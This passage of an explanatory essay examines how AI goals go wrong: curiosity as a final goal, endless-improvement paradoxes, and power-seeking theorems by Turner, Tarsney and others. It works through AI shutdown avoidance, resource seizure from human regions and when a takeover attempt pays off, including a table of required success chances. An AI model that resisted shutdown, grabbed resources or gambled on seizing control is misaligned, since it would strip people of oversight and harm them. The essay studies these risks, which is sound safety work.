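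Musk's best answer is that an AI would gain little by taking the Earth if it already had the rest of the solar system, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The AI could study lizard-people somewhere else. This answer is weaker for an AI that is just starting out, because nearly everything within its reach would be on Earth. Musk also assumed that extra robots would be almost identical, but Patel pointed out that an AI could make a million different kinds.

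### Studying people and looking after them

The weakest premise is probably the unstated one, that an AI preserves what interests it. Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or it might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

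Patel made a milder version of the point, saying that humans try to understand the universe without expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but created protected zones for them instead. His reply has some merit, because interference spoils many observations, and a naturalist who wants to know how animals live in the wild has good reason to leave them alone. But that would give a curious AI a reason to leave people alone, not to help them. People also protect chimpanzees out of sympathy, which a purely curious AI would lack. Musk seems to want more than curiosity too, since he told Patel that xAI would remind Grok to "expand human consciousness", a reminder that would be unnecessary if curiosity were enough.

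A curious agent can also lose interest in people. Alexander gives the example of scientists who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, learned what happened, and went back to testing how long rats would struggle before drowning. The entropy limit makes this objection more precise, since an agent rewarded for information gain has no use for people once it expects to learn nothing more from them.

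In Musk's defence, people keep producing new science, art and institutions, and an agent rewarded for compression progress might find new patterns in them for a very long time, though it might find more by making patterns of its own. An agent rewarded for prediction error would keep getting reward from unpredictable people, but it would get more from static, which is easier to produce and harder to predict. So the definitions of curiosity that would keep an agent interested in people the longest also tend to make it seek out noise.

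Even an AI with a lasting interest in people might not keep them alive if simulations took fewer resources to study. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals, run mostly crude simulations of them to learn the general principles of intelligent life, and eventually take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. Musk's point about lost information partly answers this, because real people can reveal things that the maker of a simulation didn't know to include. That gives a curious AI a good reason to be careful early on. The reason is weaker once the AI has detailed scans, and weaker still if it only wants general principles, for which a rough model may be enough.

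### Getting the intended curiosity, and changing course

The argument so far assumes that xAI could build a maximally curious AI. Alexander doubts this because training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. An AI that explores Mayan ruins and the moons of Neptune might be curious in the ordinary sense, or it might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. If it were curious only about things that already exist, it might stop people from having children, because new people would complicate its task.

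Some of these failures depend on how curiosity is defined. Alexander worries that an AI might replace people with random noise because noise is more complex, but an AI rewarded for information gain or compression progress would not be rewarded for that. The agent that Orseau and colleagues describe avoids traps it can't escape from, so it probably wouldn't empty the solar system either. A designer who could give an AI one of these formulas as its exact goal would avoid several of Alexander's examples, but nobody can do that with a large language model, whose goals come from training on text and rewarded tasks.

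Musk answered that reality is the best verifier, because a rocket with an error in its design blows up. That is a good test of whether an AI understands rockets. Patel objected that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people about what it had done, and that Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries while serving terrible governments. Musk replied that those physicists were stuck in systems they couldn't escape. This explains their behaviour but doesn't show that truth-seeking leads to good values. Musk also suggested building tools that trace a model's mistakes and deceptions to their origin, but these would help with any goal, so they aren't an argument for curiosity.

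Alexander's last objection is that the choice is hard to reverse. If Musk built an AI that follows orders, he could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. An AI that was curious above all else would have no reason to stop. It also might not help fix the mistake, since it could find insects more interesting than AI safety.

Musk could reply that control will fail anyway once AI is vastly more intelligent than people, so its values matter more than its obedience. But that would make the period in which people can still correct an AI even more valuable, and making curiosity its final goal from the start would give up that chance to correct it. Alexander doesn't object to an AI that wants to understand the universe, as long as that isn't the whole plan for keeping it safe.

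## Goals for which no plan is best

For some goals a maximiser has no best option, because it can improve on any plan by waiting a little longer or doing a little more. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock gave the example, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever. Whenever its owner plans to drink it, a later date would be better.

Suppose a bottle of wine gets better every day. Whichever day the owner chooses to drink it, the next day would be better. But an owner who always waits never drinks the wine, which is worse than drinking it on the first day. An AI told to perfect a medicine before anyone uses it would have the same problem if it could always make the medicine slightly better.

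### Waiting one more day

Suppose an agent scores n/(n + 1) for drinking a bottle of wine on day n, and 0 for never drinking it. The score is 0.5 on day 1, 0.9 on day 9 and 0.99 on day 99. It keeps rising towards 1 but never reaches it, so no day is best. If the agent decides each morning whether to wait until the next day, waiting will always look better, so it will never drink the wine and will score 0. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general pattern as an infinite sequence of choices that converges to a "limit choice" whose score is much lower than the value the earlier scores were approaching.

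Drinking the wine completes this goal, and its score has an upper limit. So a goal can be completable and bounded and still have no best plan. No plan is best here because the agent never runs out of better options. If the wine were certain to vanish after day 1,000, the best plan would be to drink it on day 1,000.

A discount factor solves the problem without a deadline:

| Day of drinking | Score on that day | Score discounted at 0.99 a day |
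|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.822 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.822 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 0.779 |
| 99 | 0.990 | 0.366 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

Days 9 and 10 tie exactly because waiting from day 9 to day 10 multiplies the wine's score by 100/99, and the discount multiplies it by 99/100. Before day 9, the wine improves faster than the discount reduces its score, and after day 10 it improves more slowly. The discount can also represent a real risk. If the bottle has a 1% chance of breaking each night, the right-hand column gives the expected score of each plan, and drinking on day 9 or 10 is sensible.

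Without such a risk, the discount factor is arbitrary, yet it determines when to open the wine. A factor of 0.9999 moves the best days to 99 and 100. Discounting also makes the agent care less about everything else in the future. With a factor of 0.99 a day, a harm a year away has to be about 39 times as large as a benefit today to outweigh it. Discounting also works only if the improvement slows down enough. If the wine got 2% better every day, waiting another day would always be better, even with a 1% daily discount.

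### Committing to a stopping point

Endless waiting can lead to something much worse than a wasted bottle. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine a man in Purgatory to whom God offers two days in Heaven in exchange for one day in Hell first. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening, God offers two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and he accepts again. God repeats the offer every evening, the man always accepts, and so he spends eternity in Hell.

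Arntzenius and his co-authors don't think any of the man's choices is irrational. They think his problem is that he can't bind himself to a plan. If he could commit to exactly 1,000 deals, he would spend 1,000 days in Hell and then 2,000 in Heaven. Meacham (2010) rejects this defence of standard decision theory in *Binding and Its Consequences*. The defence assumes that a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves, and Meacham argues that this assumption has surprising implications for other debates.

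Who is right about rationality matters less to someone designing an AI, because a programmer can prevent the disaster by building the commitment in. But the programmer still has to choose the number of deals, and no plan is best because one more deal would always have been better, as 1,001 would have been better than 1,000.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent may also put off acting even when it gains nothing by waiting. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a version of a puzzle that Yudkowsky wrote about in 2013. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step, with the same program.

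The agent reasons that it can wait, because its later self will either press the button or prove that the button will get pressed anyway. The later self reasons the same way, and so does every self after it, so the agent never presses the button. Each step of the argument relies on a later one, and there is no last step at which the agent has to act.

The mistake depends on the agent trusting whatever its later self can prove. Fallenstein and Soares study agents that rewrite their own programs only after proving that the change is at least as good as a default action. Such an agent can't work out every decision its successor will make, so it needs a general reason to trust the successor's proofs. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a proof system of this kind is inconsistent if it proves its own consistency. An agent that uses such an inconsistent system can prove anything,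 including that it should wait.

Without this trust, the agent can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. But it also can't justify harmless changes to its own program. Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial repairs:

- **Weaker successors.** Each version of the agent uses a weaker proof system than the one before, which it can safely trust. An agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself only seven times.
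- **Limited trust.** An endless series of versions can trust one another about claims that a computer can check up to any given time, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by step t". "Someone will eventually press the button" is not a claim of this kind, because no amount of waiting could prove it false.

Discounting helps with the second repair. The weights of all future steps add up to a finite total, so the agent can calculate the most that everything after a given date could matter. It can then reduce a comparison of two endless plans to claims about finite stretches of time. Discounting also gives the agent a direct reason to act, since pressing the button now scores 1 and pressing it tomorrow scores 0.99.

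Fallenstein and Soares accept that an agent that reasons about the world only by formal proof is unrealistic. They expect the problem to affect other kinds of agents too, because the informal argument requires only that an agent trust its later self enough. An earlier design based on probabilities also turned out to have nearly the same flaw. The paradox goes away for an agent with a fixed deadline, since its self on the last day can't pass the job on.

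### When expected scores don't add up

If a score has no upper limit, a maximiser facing uncertainty may have no well-defined expected score to compare. The classic example is the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 points with probability 1/2, 4 points with probability 1/4, 8 points with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected score, so the total is infinite.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) points out that the gamble is then better than every one of its possible prizes. An agent would therefore swap any prize it won for a ticket to a new gamble. If someone offered it a new ticket after every win, it would never keep a prize, much as the owner of EverBetter Wine never drinks it.

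An agent with an unbounded score can also accept a series of bets that are each favourable but together guarantee a loss. In an example from Arntzenius and colleagues, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. The second bet loses $4 if the first tails comes on toss 1 and wins $9 if it comes on toss 2, for an expected gain of 25 cents. The remaining bets are also favourable, but the stakes keep growing, and each win comes with a loss one dollar larger than the agent's total winnings. Arntzenius and colleagues still think a reasonable agent can have an unbounded score. They again blame the loss on the agent's inability to commit, this time to a limited number of bets.

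The problem can arise even when nobody offers the agent a gamble. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), De Blanc considers an agent that doesn't know how its environment works and gives some probability to every possibility that a computer program could describe. The agent's score is computable and has no limit. De Blanc proves that the expected score of any untried action then fails to converge, meaning that the total never settles on a fixed number as more possibilities are added.

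The proof compares how quickly probabilities shrink with how quickly scores grow. The probabilities may fall very fast, but they have a computable lower bound. Some short programs produce outputs that, as a sequence, grow faster than any computable function. By choosing environments with scores on this scale, de Blanc finds infinitely many for which probability times score is at least 1 in absolute value. A sum with infinitely many terms that large can't converge.

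*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and score their whole stream of observations. If the score has no upper limit, every policy's expected score is infinite or undefined. If the score also has no lower limit, every policy's expected score is undefined. The agent therefore can't use expected scores to choose between building a factory and doing nothing.

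The finite size of the reachable universe doesn't remove the problem, because this agent assigns some probability to being wrong about physics. No real AI system considers every computable world, though, and de Blanc lists considering a smaller set of possibilities as one way to avoid the problem. The agent could also have an uncomputable score, or one that depends on something other than its observations. De Blanc thinks the simplest solution may be a bounded score, which guarantees that the expected score converges.

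### Reckless or timid

Even when every expected score is finite, tiny chances of enormous payoffs can dominate an agent's choices. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket would give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

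Every swap looks good, but the whole series looks terrible. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such prospects must have at least one of three unwelcome properties:

- **Recklessness:** for any certain payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, there is some finite payoff so large that the agent prefers that small chance of getting it.
- **Timidity:** sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
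- **Non-transitivity:** the agent prefers A to B and B to C, but does not prefer A to C.

The proof follows the devil's method. If the agent isn't timid, some larger payoff can make up for each slight fall in probability, so a chain of improvements leads from a certain payoff to one whose probability is as small as the devil likes. If the agent's preferences are also transitive, it must prefer the last prospect to the first, which makes it reckless.

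An agent that maximises expected value is reckless or timid depending only on whether value has an upper limit. Suppose a gamble has a one-in-a-trillion chance of paying off. If value is unbounded, some payoff is worth more than a trillion times the certain one, so the agent gives up the certain payoff to gamble. The following table compares an agent that scores each year as one point with an agent that scores y years as y/(y + 100), which never reaches 1.

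| Swaps | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works | Expected years | Expected bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% | 9.99 | 0.091 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 99.5% | 99,501 | 0.9940 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 99.4% | 994,015 | 0.9939 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ | About 10⁴⁹'⁹⁷⁸ | Less than 10⁻²¹ |

The first agent never wants to stop swapping. The second stops after five swaps, when it has a good chance of getting 100,000 years. It turns down another 900,000 years to avoid lowering that chance by a tenth of a percentage point.

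A reckless agent might also never stop doing research. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, under weak assumptions, such an agent will prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite one. They imagine a future civilisation that is almost certain infinite payoffs are impossible and must choose between building a utopia and looking for a way to get an infinite payoff. If it were obsessed with infinite payoffs, it would probably put nearly all its resources into the search and continue even as its doubts grew, since it might never become completely certain that the search was hopeless.

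Ignoring probabilities below some threshold doesn't work well either. With a threshold of 0.00001, an agent with an unbounded score would still give up any guaranteed score for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one. Nearly any outcome also falls below the threshold if the agent describes it in enough detail. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version that ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes, except to break ties. But it still treats probabilities just above and just below the threshold very differently.

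*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024) responds to the paradox by treating decision theory as a tool that people can set aside when it gives bad results. That is reasonable advice for a person, but an AI built to maximise an expected score has no other way to choose unless its designer provides one.

### What a bounded score leaves open

A bounded score makes expected scores converge and stops the agent from giving up everything for a remote chance of a huge finite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas nevertheless find timidity implausible as an account of what is good. If value has a limit, the worth of helping people here could depend on how many happy people live in distant galaxies, because those people might already have brought total value close to the limit. These drawbacks probably matter less to an AI designer. An agent that turns down enormous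 gains to avoid small risks may be wrong about what is good, but it is easier to live with than one that accepts every swap.

A bounded agent can still give too much weight to remote possibilities, as the cauldron-filling maximiser does. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the highest value the agent can assign, and further benefits add almost nothing. So the agent may choose an action that helps a few people only if the conspiracy is real over one that helps everyone only if it isn't.

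The bound is also easy to lose. Suppose a designer isn't sure which of several scores is right and has the agent maximise a weighted sum of them. If one score has no upper limit and the others don't cancel it out, the sum has no upper limit either, however little weight that score gets. Beckstead and Thomas make this point about people who are unsure which moral theory is true. One alternative they mention is to follow only the theory that seems most likely.

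A bound on the score doesn't determine when the agent should act. The wine's score never exceeds 1, and pressing the button scores at most 1, but both agents can wait forever.

### Rules for acting and stopping

Pollock's later work suggests that an agent can act without first finding the best plan. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock describes an office robot that has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to the first office is better than delivering it to the second. Delivering it to the second office and then recharging the battery is better than only delivering it to the first, but delivering it to the first and then recharging is better still. Adding a useful step to the worse of two plans can nearly always make it the better one.

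This example shows only that comparing small plans in isolation is a mistake. A robot with a finite number of possible lives could still have a best plan for its whole life. In a summary of his book *Thinking about Acting*, in *Publications* (2013), Pollock says that a best overall plan may not exist, and that real agents couldn't find it if it did. He proposes that the agent keep a master plan, judge each new plan by what it adds to the master plan, and make improvements as it finds them, so that decision-making becomes "a non-terminating process without a precise target".

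This process never ends, but the robot delivers documents in the meantime. Karpathy's autoresearch loop has a similar advantage, because it keeps the best training code found so far, which a person can use at any time. The approach works less well when acting uses up the opportunity, as drinking the wine does. The agent then needs a deadline, a discount factor or a threshold for "good enough". Satisficing agents apply such a threshold to every choice.

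The goal of endless improvement includes none of these, so the designer has to add a rule for when to act and a rule for when to stop. These rules must take priority over the score, because an agent that can reconsider its deadline each morning, using the same comparison that made it wait the day before, will keep postponing it.

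## Why goals without end favour gathering resources

An agent that keeps putting off its goal can spend the delay gathering money, machines or computing power, and for many goals that is the best use of the time. Most of the formal results on resource gathering don't depend on the goal being endless. Endlessness can look like the cause because the best-known examples of AI systems that gather resources without limit have endless goals.

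### Drives that most goals share

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that highly capable AI systems would tend to develop "basic AI drives", whatever their designers built them to do. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists these as self-improvement, keeping one's goals unchanged, self-protection, acquiring resources and rational economic behaviour. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) illustrates the reasoning with an agent that always takes the action it expects to produce the most paperclips. The agent expects fewer paperclips if someone destroys it or changes its goal, and more if it has more resources. It therefore has reason to protect itself and its goal and to acquire resources, though it values none of these for their own sake.

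Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. The thesis is that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

The thesis doesn't mention endless goals, though one standard illustration is an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of π, which could always use more computers. But Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the Earth into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, and a proof would complete that goal. Russell's remark that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead concerns a job that takes a few minutes. That robot has reason to survive until it delivers the coffee, while the agent calculating π has reason to survive forever. So endlessness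 seems to affect how many resources an agent has reason to gather and how long it has reason to survive, more than whether it has reason to do either.

### A second factory

Suppose an AI agent runs a factory that makes 10 units a day. It can stop production for 30 days to build a second factory, after which the two together make 20 units a day. If the agent wants to make as many units as possible in T days, it compares 10 × T with 20 × (T − 30). The two totals are equal when T is 60, so building the second factory yields more units only if the deadline is more than 60 days away.

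Now suppose there is no deadline, but the agent has a daily discount factor γ. The single factory is worth 10/(1 − γ). Two factories are worth 20 × γ³⁰/(1 − γ), because their output starts 30 days late. Building is better if a unit made 30 days from now counts for more than half as much as a unit made today. This requires γ³⁰ to be more than 1/2, so γ must be above about 0.977.

| Goal | Keep one factory | Stop and build a second |
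|---|---|---|
| Most units in 40 days | 400 units | 200 units |
| Most units in 60 days | 600 units | 600 units |
| Most units in 100 days | 1,000 units | 1,400 units |
| Most units, endless time, γ = 0.97 | Worth 333 | Worth 267 |
| Most units, endless time, γ = 0.99 | Worth 1,000 | Worth 1,479 |
| 500 units as soon as possible | 50 days | 55 days |
| 1,000 units as soon as possible | 100 days | 80 days |

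A deadline removes the incentive to build only if it is near. The bottom two rows show that an agent with a goal it can complete will also build if the job is large enough, here more than 600 units. An agent with an endless goal won't build if it discounts the future steeply.

Having no deadline matters more when the agent can keep expanding. Suppose each further factory also takes 30 days to build, with all production stopped, and adds 10 units a day. An agent with a 365-day deadline builds six more factories, which takes 180 days, and then produces until the end. An agent with no deadline stops expanding at three factories if its discount factor is 0.99, and at 33 if it is 0.999. Without discounting, another factory always looks worthwhile, so the agent keeps building and never makes a single unit, just as the owner of the ever-improving wine never drinks it.

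### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares offer a general model of an agent that can take resources from one place to use in another. Their universe has a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there, and an action may use resources up or produce new ones. The agent's score is a sum with one term for each region:

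U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the state of region i when the agent stops. The agent follows whichever feasible plan has the highest score.

They use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan in one region that returns any resources it borrows and at some point yields extra. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to build but later repay it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, restates their results as three theorems:

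- If the agent is indifferent to a region, it loses nothing by adding a cheap lunch there to its best plan, provided that the lunch borrows only spare resources.
- If the extra resources would raise its score elsewhere, every best plan takes resources from that region.
- If the agent does care about the region, but the region's state can change its score by at most c, it still takes the resources whenever they would add more than c elsewhere.

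The proof starts with the best plan that leaves the region alone and adds a "cheap lunch", a way to extract the region's resources using only what the plan has spare and then replacing it. The rest of the plan can go ahead as before, and extra resources never remove an option. So an agent that doesn't care about the state of the region never does better by leaving it alone, and does worse if the extra resources are useful anywhere. An agent that does care still takes the resources if they are worth more to it elsewhere. For example, it takes them if the state of the region where people live is worth at most 5 points to it and the resources would add 6 points elsewhere.

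This model does not rely on the goal being endless. The agent eventually halts, only the final state counts, and the score has an upper limit because there are finitely many states. The agent just needs enough time for a "cheap lunch" to return more resources than it uses, as the second factory needed more than 60 days.

Some critics predicted that powerful AI would leave people alone because resources are plentiful, or would trade with them because trade is profitable. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that their agent trades only while trading yields more than taking. But the agent is the only one making choices in their model, so resistance can appear only as an increase in the resources an action requires. If people defended their region so well that taking its resources used up more than it yielded, the theorems wouldn't apply.

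Thorstad objects that the results are unsurprising, since everyone knew that an agent indifferent to people would treat them badly. Designers choose how much the agent cares about each region, and if they give the human region a high weight, the agent will move resources into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares anticipate part of this objection with a toy universe made of bits, in which the agent burns some bits for energy to switch on others. An agent that gives the human region a high weight still interferes with it, switching on as many bits there as it can and burning the rest. Whether that is good for people depends on whether they want what the agent's score rewards, which the theorems don't address.

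### Staying switched on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what an agent would do under most possible rewards. The agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. It carries on forever, knows exactly how its world works and always acts optimally.

In their toy example, the agent starts at a junction with three exits. One leads to a shutdown state that it can never leave. The left exit leads to a room with two further states, only one of which it can stay in, and the right exit leads to a similar room where it can stay in either. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as how well the agent can do from there, averaged over possible reward functions:

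POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the highest discounted total reward the agent can reach from s. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one random number. Each of the two further states on the right has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two such numbers.

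Their main results compare how many reward functions favour each choice. They start with any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues prove, with some conditions on how the states connect, that if the options after going right include a copy of the options after going left, at least as many shuffles favour right as favour left. In the proof, if a shuffle makes left better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right makes right better. Each shuffle that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so shuffles favouring left can't outnumber those favouring right. The result holds at every discount factor.

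Another of their theorems does rely on endless time, because it covers agents that maximise their average reward over an infinite future. What happens along the way doesn't affect that average, so only where the agent ends up matters. Shutdown is just one place to end up, so for most shuffles the agent does better to avoid it. In Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings available. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that at least three-quarters of shuffles favour avoiding shutdown in the toy example, whereas the earlier paper had shown this for at least half. It also extends the approach to satisficers.

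The toy example also shows roughly how much an endless horizon adds to the tendency to avoid shutdown. Suppose again that every state's reward is a random number from the same range. An agent that counts only the reward from its next step chooses shutdown one time in three, because shutdown is one of three states it can reach in one step. An agent that counts only the endless long run chooses it at most one time in four. Both usually avoid shutdown, so the endless horizon makes only a modest difference here. The difference would be far larger in a large world. With a million places to settle, the long-run agent would choose shutdown about once in a million cases, while a next-step agent with three exits would still choose it a third of the time. However, a very long but finite horizon would have nearly the same effect as an endless one.

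Optimal agents don't always seek power in this sense. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, one route leads to a position from which the agent can reach three endpoints, and a shorter route leads directly to two of them. The first position has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But two times in three, the best endpoint is on the shorter route, and the agent then has no reason to take the longer one.

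Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with a discount factor close to 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others; their theorems don't model taking resources from anyone. They also caution that real agents rarely act optimally or see their whole environment, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity. Arguing from instrumental convergence to human extinction requires the third claim. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but concern for other people, fairness and the law would keep Thorstad from robbing a bank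 even with no chance of getting caught. Agents have several goals and don't always sacrifice the others for one.

Thorstad's sharpest objection to the shutdown theorems is a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' own theorem implies that most shuffles favour entering it. A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then designers could make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland. The defender could instead reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then the number of states isn't a good guide to behaviour, which undermines the argument that shutdown is unattractive because it is only one state.

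This seems right as a criticism of the counting. The result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, and it is odd to treat "shut down" as a single state. The world goes on after a robot is switched off, and a robot that cares about paperclips or people has preferences about what happens afterwards.

Thorstad also points out that an agent maximises its own rewards, not shuffled versions of them. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most shuffles of a decent person's values would favour one of the bad options, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to choose one. So the theorems matter only if training is likely to give an agent something like a random set of values. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

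Thorstad doubts that training will go wrong on that scale. The documented cases, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests, usually involved very simple systems. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands what people would object to, but much weaker evidence of what a future agent would do after long training on some other objective.

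The philosopher Dmitri Gallow considered agents with randomly drawn desires and found only a few shared tendencies. According to Thorstad, these are to preserve their options and current goals, and to leave less to chance. Gallow doesn't think seeking power over people is one of them. Disempowering humanity could even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer others to interact with. An agent that tends to keep its options open also need not try to make them as secure as possible. It might prefer to stay switched on without being willing to fight a war over it.

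### Power without endless time

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees with the critics that nobody had satisfactorily stated or proved the general claim, and tries to do both. Tarsney's model is the clearest evidence that power-seeking doesn't require an endless goal. The agent makes a finite series of choices, some followed by chance events, and ends at one of finitely many outcomes. Its score always lies between 0 and 1, and it maximises its expected score.

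The agent's final goal is a random scoring rule, subject to three conditions. Swapping the scores of any outcomes leaves the rule equally likely, no range of rules has zero probability, and the agent is almost certain not to score every outcome the same. In this model, having more power means being able to bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. Tarsney considers several versions of "wider" and proves different results for them:

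- If one position allows everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it than to choose the other.
- If it extends the agent's options in every direction, a random agent is almost certain to choose it.
- If it extends them in every direction only after some outcomes have swapped places, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it.

The idea behind the second result is that the stronger position lets the agent start with the best it can do from the weaker position and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, whatever it counts as better. So unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, it can do strictly better from the stronger position.

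Gallow remarked that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivially true, and Tarsney accepts that these first two results are elementary. But they also imply that an agent would take some risk to gain power. The results also cover several of Omohundro's drives. An agent that survives can usually still bring about whatever its death would have, and it has other options too. Free information never removes an option, since the agent can ignore it. Money and energy fit less neatly, because assuming that they help with everything is an idealisation.

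The main limit is that real choices usually open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent, which scores three outcomes 1 and the other 0, expects a score of 1 in A and 5/6 in B, so it prefers A. A hard-to-please agent, which scores one outcome 1 and the others 0, expects 1/3 in A and 1/2 in B, so it prefers B. No ranking of A and B by power predicts both choices.

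The uncertainty shrinks when an agent can gain near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would do well by almost any scoring rule. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI with a good chance of taking over than of one in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and means giving up a quiet life.

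An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so accommodating that any of them could choose the toppings, so each has complete power over the order. Gaining power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. When an agent would have reason to disempower others is still an open question.

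Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and some might be averse to seeking power. Designers could also succeed in giving an AI values that make its power harmless.

### Worth having and worth fighting for

All these results concern whether more resources would help an agent. Whether it should try to take them from someone who resists also depends on what it can achieve without them. Suppose an agent expects a score of u if it works peacefully and v if it seizes control, and a failed attempt scores 0. Then an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than u/v.

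| Agent | Score if peaceful | Score if a takeover succeeds | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers a parcel, already 95% reliable | 0.95 | 1 | Over 95% |
| Makes as many paperclips as it can this week | 1,000 | 1,100 | Over 91% |
| Wants one unlikely outcome, bounded score | 0.01 | 1 | Over 1% |
| Makes paperclips without limit or deadline | 1,000,000 | 10³⁰ | Over 1 in 10²⁴ |

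The numbers are invented, but they show how much the answer can vary among agents that would all gain from more resources. The parcel agent and the weekly paperclip maker have little reason to fight, because they can already get nearly everything they want. The unlimited paperclip maker will gamble on almost any chance of winning. An endless horizon and an unbounded score matter most here, because together they can make the possible prize vastly larger than what the agent already has. A bounded score discourages fighting only if the agent can get most of that score peacefully, which the agent in the third row can't.

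Tarsney argues more generally that near-absolute power would tempt most maximisers unless their prospects without it were already very good or the drawbacks of seeking it were very large. People can influence both conditions by making theft difficult and by giving AI systems goals that they can largely achieve without such power.

### Whether an AI would improve itself

Self-improvement is on Omohundro's list and looks like the most useful resource of all. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (If Anyone Builds It) states the usual view that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with nearly any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that many such AIs would have good reason not to, because a more capable successor could threaten the original AI just as a superhuman AI could threaten people.

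Suppose a paperclip-making AI trains a more capable successor and gives it the same objective. If the objective rewards each AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two become rivals. The AI could try to avoid this by having both share a single objective, or by retraining itself instead of building a separate successor. Salib argues that neither would be enough, because AI systems often learn goals that were only correlated with reward during training. The original might have learned to value bending metal into paperclip shapes. Its successor might find that casting them is faster and come to value casting. The original would then consider the successor a disaster, however many paperclips it made.

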